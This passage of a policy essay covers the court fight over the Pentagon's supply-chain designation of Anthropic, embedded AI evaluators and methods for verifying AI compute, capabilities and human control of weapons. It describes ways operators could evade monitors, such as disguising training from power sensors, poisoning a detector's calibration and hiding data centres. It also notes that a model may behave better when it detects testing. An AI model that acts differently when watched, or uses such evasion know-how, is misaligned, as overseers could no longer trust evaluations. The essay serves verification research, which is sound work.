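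On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority decided that the law did not require hostile intent, but the one dissenting judge thought it did.

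The D.C. Circuit majority cited as evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable.

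The California ruling did not lift the second designation, which remained in force after the appeal (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In October, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not ruled on it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

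### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A ministry that runs a model on an isolated classified network has its own copy. The prompts, answers and logs stay on the ministry's computers, and the developer normally has no connection to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

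Anthropic could influence how Claude Gov behaved but could not watch how the Pentagon used it. If an officer broke the agreed limits, the company would probably find out only from a customer, a cleared employee on site or a leak. In the Maven system, Palantir was also an intermediary between Anthropic and the officers.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, even if the developer cannot see the network. But after the September ruling, a refusal may help the Pentagon exclude the developer. The developer could instead ask for usage logs, though that might also be risky because the law's definition of a supply chain risk includes extracting data. No court has decided whether this definition covers a developer that receives usage logs by agreement.

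In February 2026, OpenAI said that under its agreement with the Pentagon, its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software under OpenAI's control and cleared OpenAI staff involved. This could let OpenAI see more of how its models are used than a supplier that hands over a copy of its model. No outsider has confirmed how much OpenAI's staff can see, and the staff may not be free to tell anyone else.

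The former officials warned that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The Pentagon has a fair point too, since commanders need to know in advance what a model will refuse to do. Cleared government testers could measure these refusals before deployment and give the results to the Pentagon and the companies.

A supplier is a poor substitute for a public monitor because it wants to keep its customer and voters did not choose it to decide what an army may do. An inspector general with full access to the logs would be better placed to find out whether a ministry had kept to its limits.

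### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match the commitment. METR had begun working at Anthropic a month earlier, and its work there gives some idea of what an embedded evaluator might do.

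On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The pledges and the accord concern AI companies, not the ministries and banks that use their models. An embedded evaluator might learn that a new model deceives its users, but would not see how large a payment a bank lets it make, or the logs on a classified network, which even the developer cannot read. An external auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own controls while an army used the model in ways those controls were not designed to cover.

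The promises could still help financial firms indirectly. Most British firms rely on suppliers' assurances for important systems. An evaluator's published report would be better evidence, and a supervisor could ask whether a bank had read it.

Extending the promises to defence would require a further agreement, because a developer cannot invite an evaluator into a customer's classified network. The Pentagon could write into its contracts a right of access for evaluators who hold security clearances and report to Congress as well as to the department.

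### Independence, secrecy and capture

Outsiders stationed permanently inside an organisation have the most opportunities to notice a problem, but they can still miss it. American banking regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Dozens were working at JPMorgan in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The examiners depended on the bank to tell them where to look, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had omitted the portfolio's performance data from some of its regular reports to its regulator.

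Examiners may also come to share the bank's point of view, which is known as capture. They work in its offices, rely on its staff for explanations and may hope to be hired there. For one year after leaving the regulator, senior bank examiners in the United States may not take a job with a bank they recently supervised. Rotating examiners between banks also helps, but it replaces people who have learned how a particular bank works.

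The risk of capture is greater in defence because secrecy limits who can serve as an examiner. Few AI experts hold the necessary security clearances, and many of those few have worked for the armed forces or their contractors. If the ministry under examination also controls the clearances, it can exclude a critic without answering the criticism. A legislature could reduce this risk by paying the examiners itself, appointing them for fixed terms and having another agency handle their clearances.

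Loosening secrecy also creates risks, because an enemy might bribe or hack any additional person who learns a targeting system's weaknesses. A ministry could reasonably limit the most sensitive material to a handful of examiners, provided someone outside the ministry helped choose them.

An operator's control over publication can also weaken an otherwise independent examiner. When an operator may delete anything it calls confidential, readers cannot tell whether it has protected a secret or hidden a failure. The examiner could send the full text and a list of every deletion to a supervisor or a legislative committee, and the operator could still remove secrets from the public version. Under this arrangement, someone other than Anthropic could have judged whether the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report needed to stay secret.

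## Verification at declared sites

An operator can mislead even an examiner who has extensive access. The model on the test computer may differ from the one in use, and a log may leave out a night's work. The evidence an examiner needs depends on what the operator claims.

| Claim | Example in defence | Example in finance | Evidence beyond the operator's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute was used | A ministry's data centre has trained no large model | A fund's chips only predict prices | Chip counts, power readings, repeated calculations |
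| What a model can do | A ministry's model cannot break into a power grid | A trading agent refuses to act on an inside tip | Tests on the same copy that the operator runs |
| What a deployed system may do | A drone attacks only after an officer approves | An agent cannot place orders above $5 million | Sealed records of attacks; exchanges' records of orders |

Verifying one claim about a model at a declared site provides little evidence for the others. For example, inspectors who confirm a model's size still know little about what it is authorised to do, since a very small model may have the authority to fire a weapon and a very large one may only draft letters.

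Most research on verification concerns compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts: establishing that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, that the declared site did nothing else, and that there are no secret sites.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to expose a violation without the others, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research has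 advanced substantially.

The plan covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. This would include a frontier training run, but not the recognition software in a cheap drone or a small model that predicts share prices.

### Counting, sealing and logging

Suppose a defence ministry declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says it runs existing models there but trains no new ones. Inspectors first count the chips and record their serial numbers, then return later to recount a random sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these checks, along with cameras to ensure that no chips leave, could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

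Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers around the world, since each delay limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send validly signed replies from somewhere else.

A chip count reveals how much computing power the ministry has. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than how the ministry uses it, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

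Next, the inspectors seal the equipment. An ordinary tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened an enclosure. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. Opening the enclosure would wipe the keys that the chips use to sign their reports, and could destroy the AI chip. Similar enclosures protect other kinds of hardware, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that engineers would have to adapt them to the heat of AI chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. No finished device seems to have appeared in public.

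Security features inside an AI chip could show most clearly what the chip is doing, but such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so a single flaw might mean replacing millions of chips.

With the hardware in place, the ministry logs which program each chip runs, on what data and with what result. It keeps the logs but gives the inspectors a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash, so the ministry cannot rewrite a record undetected after it learns which ones the inspectors want to see. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, and it does not prove that the record was accurate when made.

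### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors can check whether a record is true by repeating some of the calculations. During training, the operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Inspectors load one checkpoint, run the recorded steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of scientific work, shows how to select segments fairly. The scientist first commits to hashes of the checkpoints. The verifier then selects segments using a random number that did not exist when the scientist committed, such as the code of the next block on a public ledger. The scientist therefore cannot do the selected segments honestly and fake the rest. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a test of whether the final model belongs to the recorded run, since an operator might otherwise present honest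 records of one model and use another.

Shorter segments allow more precise checks but require more stored checkpoints, and *OVIG* (2026) lets each user set this trade-off. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint from which training can resume might take up 14 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would need 14 petabytes. SciCheck reduces the storage needed by letting the scientist delete unselected segments after each pass through the data.

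Repeated calculations may not match exactly, because small differences between chips and in the order of operations change the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, and an operator can try to hide cheating within it. Baker and colleagues also describe an operator that exaggerates how much computing its declared work needed, to account for chip hours spent on secret work.

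This method puts the most valuable secrets at risk, because the inspectors need the model, code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre where the inspectors supply and run the chips while the operator guards the building and controls what leaves it. Ideally, only a pass-or-fail verdict would leave.

### Accounting for every chip

Inspectors cannot rule out undeclared work by repeating the declared work, but they can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 A100 chips perform 10²⁵ operations in 93 days. If the operator declares only 8 × 10²⁴ operations for that period, the declared work would take about 74 days, leaving 19 days unaccounted for.

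The ministry may have used those 19 days for a secret project, or its chips may simply have run at 32% of peak speed. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have programmed it. Inspectors can therefore use the calculation to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

Power sensors could help verify what a site's chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

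The researchers then tried four ways to disguise training as ordinary use. A detector developed without examples of the disguise being tested caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates with ordinary use, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

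Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so there was no need to guess how an operator might cheat. On one test day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method's weakness is its reliance on a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector learns to accept training. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 calibration samples made the detector miss one disguised run completely, without increasing false alarms. The detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it on such training would not have exposed the sabotage.

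Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A large site would also need a much lower false-alarm rate, because one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would mean about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could choose to respond only when alarms came from many chips at once, as they should during a large training run, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

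A trading firm that legitimately trains price-prediction models every day would set off the sensor every day. Inspectors would need to distinguish the training of a price model from that of a language model, and neither experiment tested this.

### Limits on the network

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry text to users, but training a large model across groups would be impractical because it requires the chips to exchange a lot of data.

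For example, if the groups were training a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, they would exchange about 200 gigabytes after every training step. A group that produces 100,000 fragments of text a second, with 200 bytes of packaging for each, sends only 20 megabytes a second. If inspectors capped the connection at that speed, one exchange would take almost three hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take more than three years.

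Newer training methods exchange data less often, which weakens the limit. The limit also does not prevent fine-tuning, which can take place inside a single group.

Inspectors could also tap the cables that connect a site to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all the traffic, so that inspectors can later demand the original of any item. Optical splitters let each side observe the signals, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built. The gateway also removes timing patterns in which an operator could hide information.

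Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make the results of secret work harder to send out, but would not prevent the work itself. Inspectors would also have to guard the doors, because someone could carry a model out on a disk.

### Inspectors as a substitute

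Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they surveyed need years of development, but they argue that greater access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors who can trace cables and count chips do not need chips with built-in location verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, while only three included repeating declared work. They also describe a fallback for when no check gives enough assurance, in which the operator switches off the chips and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

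Inspectors may see a great deal unrelated to compliance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national-security work.

Interviews and whistleblowers work best when many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. A ministry could choose a much smaller group and vet its members carefully, and automated AI research may further reduce the number of people needed.

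| Method | Readiness at the end of 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Ready, if inspectors may enter | Total computing power and its location |
| Seals and cameras | Ordinary ones are ready; self-wiping enclosures are not | Layout of the site |
| Hashed logs | Hashing is routine; proof that logs are complete is not | Little, until inspectors ask for the originals |
| Repeated training segments | Research stage | Models, code and data, unless a trusted cluster protects them |
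| Power sensors | Successful tests on single chips | Type and timing of work |
| Network limits | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment | Layout of connections |
| Network taps | Design stage | Volume and timing of traffic; contents if inspectors ask for them |
| Inspectors and interviews | Ready | Whatever inspectors see or staff reveal |

These ratings are judgements, and they depend on who is being inspected. A method that would catch a trading firm breaking the rules might fail against a state that can design its own chips and order its citizens to lie.

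### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can check only a sample of the work. The arithmetic is the same as for rare errors in a run of decisions. If a share f of the work is undeclared or falsely declared, n independent random checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of work undeclared | Chance that 100 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
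|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The size of the site hardly affects these figures, provided the sample is a small part of the whole. But the same percentage amounts to far more computing at a larger site. At 40% utilisation, 2% of a year's work on 10,000 A100s is about 8 × 10²³ operations, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ for powerful models. On 100,000 H100s it is 2.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. Inspectors would need 373 checks at the larger site for a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations.

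The formula assumes that the samples are random and the records are complete. A secret run that left no record cannot appear in a sample of records. Inspectors should therefore pick a chip from the inventory and an hour at random, ask for the record of what the chip did in that hour, and count a missing record as a failure. This method works only if the inventory lists every chip.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects false work. If a check detects it only half the time, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching an operator that hides 2% of its work. Honest records can also fail. If 1% of them cannot be reproduced, 149 checks will produce about 1.5 false alarms on average, so the parties need an agreed way to investigate a failure before anyone makes an accusation.

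Daley points out that detecting a secret run gives inspectors information but no warning if the operator has already trained and copied the model.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

To verify what a model can do, inspectors must confirm that they are testing the one in use. They can hash the model's weights during the test and compare the result with a hash of the weights in use. For a bank's agent or a ministry's planning tool, the comparison should also cover the instructions and connected tools.

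The operator may want to protect the model's weights, and the inspectors may want to keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, is meant to run only a program that both sides have approved and to hide each side's data from the other. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state.

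Even a perfectly secure test reveals little if its questions are poor. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing AI too immature to verify many important properties. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in use.

### Why human control of weapons is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can often measure the object that a treaty limits. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20, and inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. No existing method can prove that a model will not recommend a disastrous escalation, and attempts to interpret a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

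Fujimoto and Benz are right about a model's behaviour, but compute is different because the current a chip draws is a physical quantity. They themselves suggest studying whether limits on compute could reduce the risks of military AI. They expect computing power to correspond more closely to danger in military systems than in AI generally, though that seems doubtful for cheap drones.

Human control of a drone may depend on a single setting. An inspector could confirm that the drone waits for an officer's approval, and the army could switch the setting off or install new software the next day. Replacing a missile's warheads, by contrast, takes people, vehicles and time, which gives others a chance to notice.

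Designers could build drones that run only software inspectors have approved. But an army at war may need to update its drones every week and would not want to wait for foreign inspectors to approve each update. Designers could instead build in a physical switch that fires the weapon only after an operator sends a radio signal. An enemy can jam that signal, however, which gives armies a strong reason to let drones attack without it.

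Another approach is to verify each attack afterwards. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and did. An outside body would hold only a code calculated from the record. If someone later questioned an attack, the armed forces would have to produce a record that matched the code. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposed methods for arms inspections and continuous verification. Continuous checks matter especially for software, because an inspection shows only how a system was set up on the day of the visit.

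Sealed records could help resolve disputes like the one over the strike on a school in Minab. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) cites a Military Times investigation that identified the likely cause as old data in the Maven system, which still listed the school as a military compound. A sealed record could confirm or refute that finding.

The sampling formula applies here too. In a campaign with 400 attacks a day, inspectors who checked a random 149 of a month's 12,000 records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved attack if 2% of attacks lacked approval. But an army could leave those attacks unrecorded. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the number of records with the munitions used, although armies also lose munitions and fire them in training, which could explain a mismatch.

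A matching code proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that a person made the decision. A program could imitate the officer's key press, and an officer who approves every proposal without reading it would leave a perfect record. Approval times would reveal some of these cases.

The codes themselves would reveal little, especially if the army delivered them in monthly batches that concealed the pace of operations. A state could also give them to its own legislature or inspector general instead of a rival, which would make the system useful without a treaty.

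### Why trading leaves better evidence

When a fund says that its agent never places an order above $5 million, its supervisor can check the claim without inspecting the agent. The broker and the exchange record every order that passes through them. If an order leads to a trade, the firm on the other side and the clearing house also have records. To hide a $20 million order, the fund would need several organisations to falsify their records, and some of them have opposing interests. The supervisor can also check every order against the limit by computer instead of relying on a sample.

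Independent records help only if someone checks them. For years, the American fund manager Bernard Madoff reported trades to his clients that he had never made. After his fraud collapsed in 2008, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the agency's staff had never verified his trading with an independent source, even though he had given them his account number at the central depository for American shares.

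An exchange's records cannot show why an agent placed an order or whether a trader approved it. A weapons inspector faces the same difficulty. The supervisor could require the trader to confirm each large order directly with the broker, which would create a record outside the fund's control. Private deals are harder to check than exchange orders, but the other party usually has its own record. The receiving bank also has a record of each payment.

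No outside party handles military orders the way a broker handles trades. Satellite images, debris and witnesses can establish that an attack took place, but not whether a person approved it.

Exchange records don't help to verify compute or capability, because they don't show what chips a fund has or what its models can do. A financial supervisor would need the same kinds of chip counts, sensors and model tests as a weapons inspector. But the supervisor has a legal right to enter a fund's buildings, and most funds could not manufacture fake chips, so it could use versions of these methods that would be too weak against a hostile state.

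### The test-ban talks and acceptable doubt

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not seismology. Inspections also created opportunities for spying.

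Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have made detection certain. If instruments recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7% chance. Inspectors would have improved these odds by visiting the most suspicious places first, but four more inspections could not have made an unverifiable ban verifiable. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

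If an operator hides 2% of a data centre's work, the formula gives an 87% chance of catching it with 100 checks and a 95% chance with 149. A government still has to decide whether that gain is worth the secrets that the extra checks might reveal about its own sites.

People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also use technical doubts to argue against it. During the Cold War, critics of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how useful it would be in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where opponents could present every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

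Daley thinks better sensors could even make agreement harder. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt, and its rival will then demand more intrusive checks. He recommends that the parties test proposed methods together before they negotiate, and measure what each method leaks as well as what it detects. Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, and AI is changing too quickly to wait that long.

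Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind, which they call a political choice. In finance, one authority can set the standard of proof for verification and make every firm in its jurisdiction meet it, whereas a state can refuse to meet a standard set by its rival.

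## Finding undeclared programmes

In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to build a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. Checks at declared AI sites could likewise miss an undeclared programme, meaning one that a monitoring rule covers but its operator hides from the monitor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several places to hide illicit AI chips: in an undeclared data centre, in a secret room inside a declared one, or among the legal chips in a declared server room.

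### What is hard to hide, and what is easy

A large programme needs chips, power, cooling, buildings and specialists, and outsiders may notice any of these.

| Trace | Who might notice it | How the operator could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers, dealers, customs officers | Smuggling or front companies |
| Power use | Grid companies | Its own generators, or a site beside a heavy user such as a smelter |
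| Cooling | Analysts of satellite and thermal images | Building underground, or releasing the heat into water |
| Construction | Satellite analysts, builders, neighbours | Converting an old factory |
| Specialist staff | Former colleagues, foreign intelligence agencies | Keeping the team small |

A programme's purpose and algorithms leave no such traces. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers admit that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because rental deals are sometimes secret. A ministry or fund could therefore rent ordinary data centres through an intermediary and spread its work across them.

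In finance, most undeclared programmes would probably not need a building. A bank that connected a rented language model to its payment system without telling its supervisor would leave traces only in the model supplier's bills, the payment records and the memories of its staff. The supervisor can demand the bank's copies of the bills and payment records. Usually, nobody outside a defence ministry can demand records from a cyber unit that runs a downloaded model on a few dozen chips.

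### How large a covert site could be

Satellite images give monitors evidence independent of permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on those sources alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. This figure comes from a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

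Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. A 10-megawatt site can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

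These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out covert sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. 10,000 H100s could exceed the European training threshold in about a month, and 100,000 could exceed the American one.

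Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States alone. A monitor would also need the grid company's cooperation, which a hostile state would be unlikely to permit.

Thermal images work poorly where water carries the heat away. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. They judged that thermal cameras would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. But laying its power cable would take a specialised ship. Perhaps only 20 to 30 suitable ships exist, and outsiders can track most of them by their transponders.

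Repairs would be a greater obstacle. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and technicians could not easily reach it. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

Better algorithms allow a hidden programme to use a smaller site. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over two years, which would reduce the site to the smallest size that satellites can detect. A secret team would benefit only from methods that it invented, stole or read about, though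 it could also start from a powerful model that anyone can download.

### Following the chips

Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had identified the companies that owned 15.7 million. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to known companies too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, though these figures are not evidence that one exists.

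Some of the missing chips are in China, where American export controls have created a large smuggling trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

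Comparing customs records from both ends of a route can reveal smuggling that neither country reports. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as different ways of classifying goods.

An estimate of a country's total computing power can be roughly right and still miss a covert programme. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on supply, with one of 2.8 million, based on the work Chinese companies do. The second involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of either total, well within the estimates' error.

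Smuggled chips do not necessarily belong to a secret programme, since the buyer may use them in an ordinary commercial data centre. A trading firm may instead buy its chips legally, as High-Flyer did.

### Staff, tenders and spies

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. A monitor could likewise look for AI researchers who stop publishing, or for specialists who leave a university and take no visible job. A lack of publications is weaker evidence now, because AI companies also leave much of their research unpublished. Job advertisements and patents are weaker evidence still, since a secret programme can recruit privately and need not file patents.

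Purchasing documents can reveal a programme's purpose, which satellite images cannot. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese armed forces published over three years. They show that the military was buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models trained on such chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) examined purchases by Chinese universities, one of which had supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. But the most sensitive purchases may never be made public, and a government that knows foreigners read its tenders can stop publishing them.

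Intelligence agencies can look further by intercepting messages, breaking into networks or recruiting insiders. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also greatly increase disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. But a state that accuses a rival often cannot show its proof without exposing the source, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such claims hard to verify.

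*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a leak becomes more likely as more people know about a programme. If each person had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, a team of 287, the number of named contributors to GPT-4, would have a 94% chance of at least one leak that year, and a team of 30 would have a 26% chance.

### Whistleblowers

Staff may know what a programme is for. Whether they report it depends partly on loyalty, as Baker and colleagues note, and partly on the law.

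In the United States, members of the armed forces may take concerns to Congress or an inspector general, and the law forbids reprisals against them. Employees of defence contractors have similar protection if they report lawbreaking or serious dangers. Intelligence staff must use special channels, usually through an inspector general, to bring classified concerns to Congress. Anyone who gives classified information to a journalist risks prosecution. Britain offers less protection, because its main whistleblowing law excludes members of the armed forces and the Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence.

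These laws protect people who report to their own government. Someone who told a foreign inspector about a secret military programme would probably be committing a serious crime. An agreement between states would have to make such reports legal, and might also need to offer asylum to the whistleblower and their family.

Whistleblowers in American finance can receive money as well as protection. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects, and in 2023 it awarded one person almost $279 million. But the tip must concern a breach of securities law. A fund that secretly trained a large model might not have broken any such law, in which case an employee who reported it would earn nothing.

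California's frontier-model law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections for automated AI research. If supervisors began asking funds about their chips, giving a false answer could also become an offence that whistleblowers are rewarded for reporting. Someone must still act on the tips. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff for years before the fraud collapsed.

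### What censuses of AGI projects found

Researchers have also tried to count AGI projects from public sources. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. Few had identifiable military connections, and those were mostly academic groups that received research funding from the US armed forces. An update by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries, again few with identifiable military connections.

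These censuses are useful as history, but a search of websites and papers could not have ruled out a secret programme. Repeating the count today would also miss much of the military's involvement, because armed forces now mostly use companies' models. The 2017 census included OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, and both companies have since agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon. A list of AGI projects would still leave out a contractor that adapts a company's model for targeting, or a fund that owns thousands of chips but has announced no plan to build AGI.

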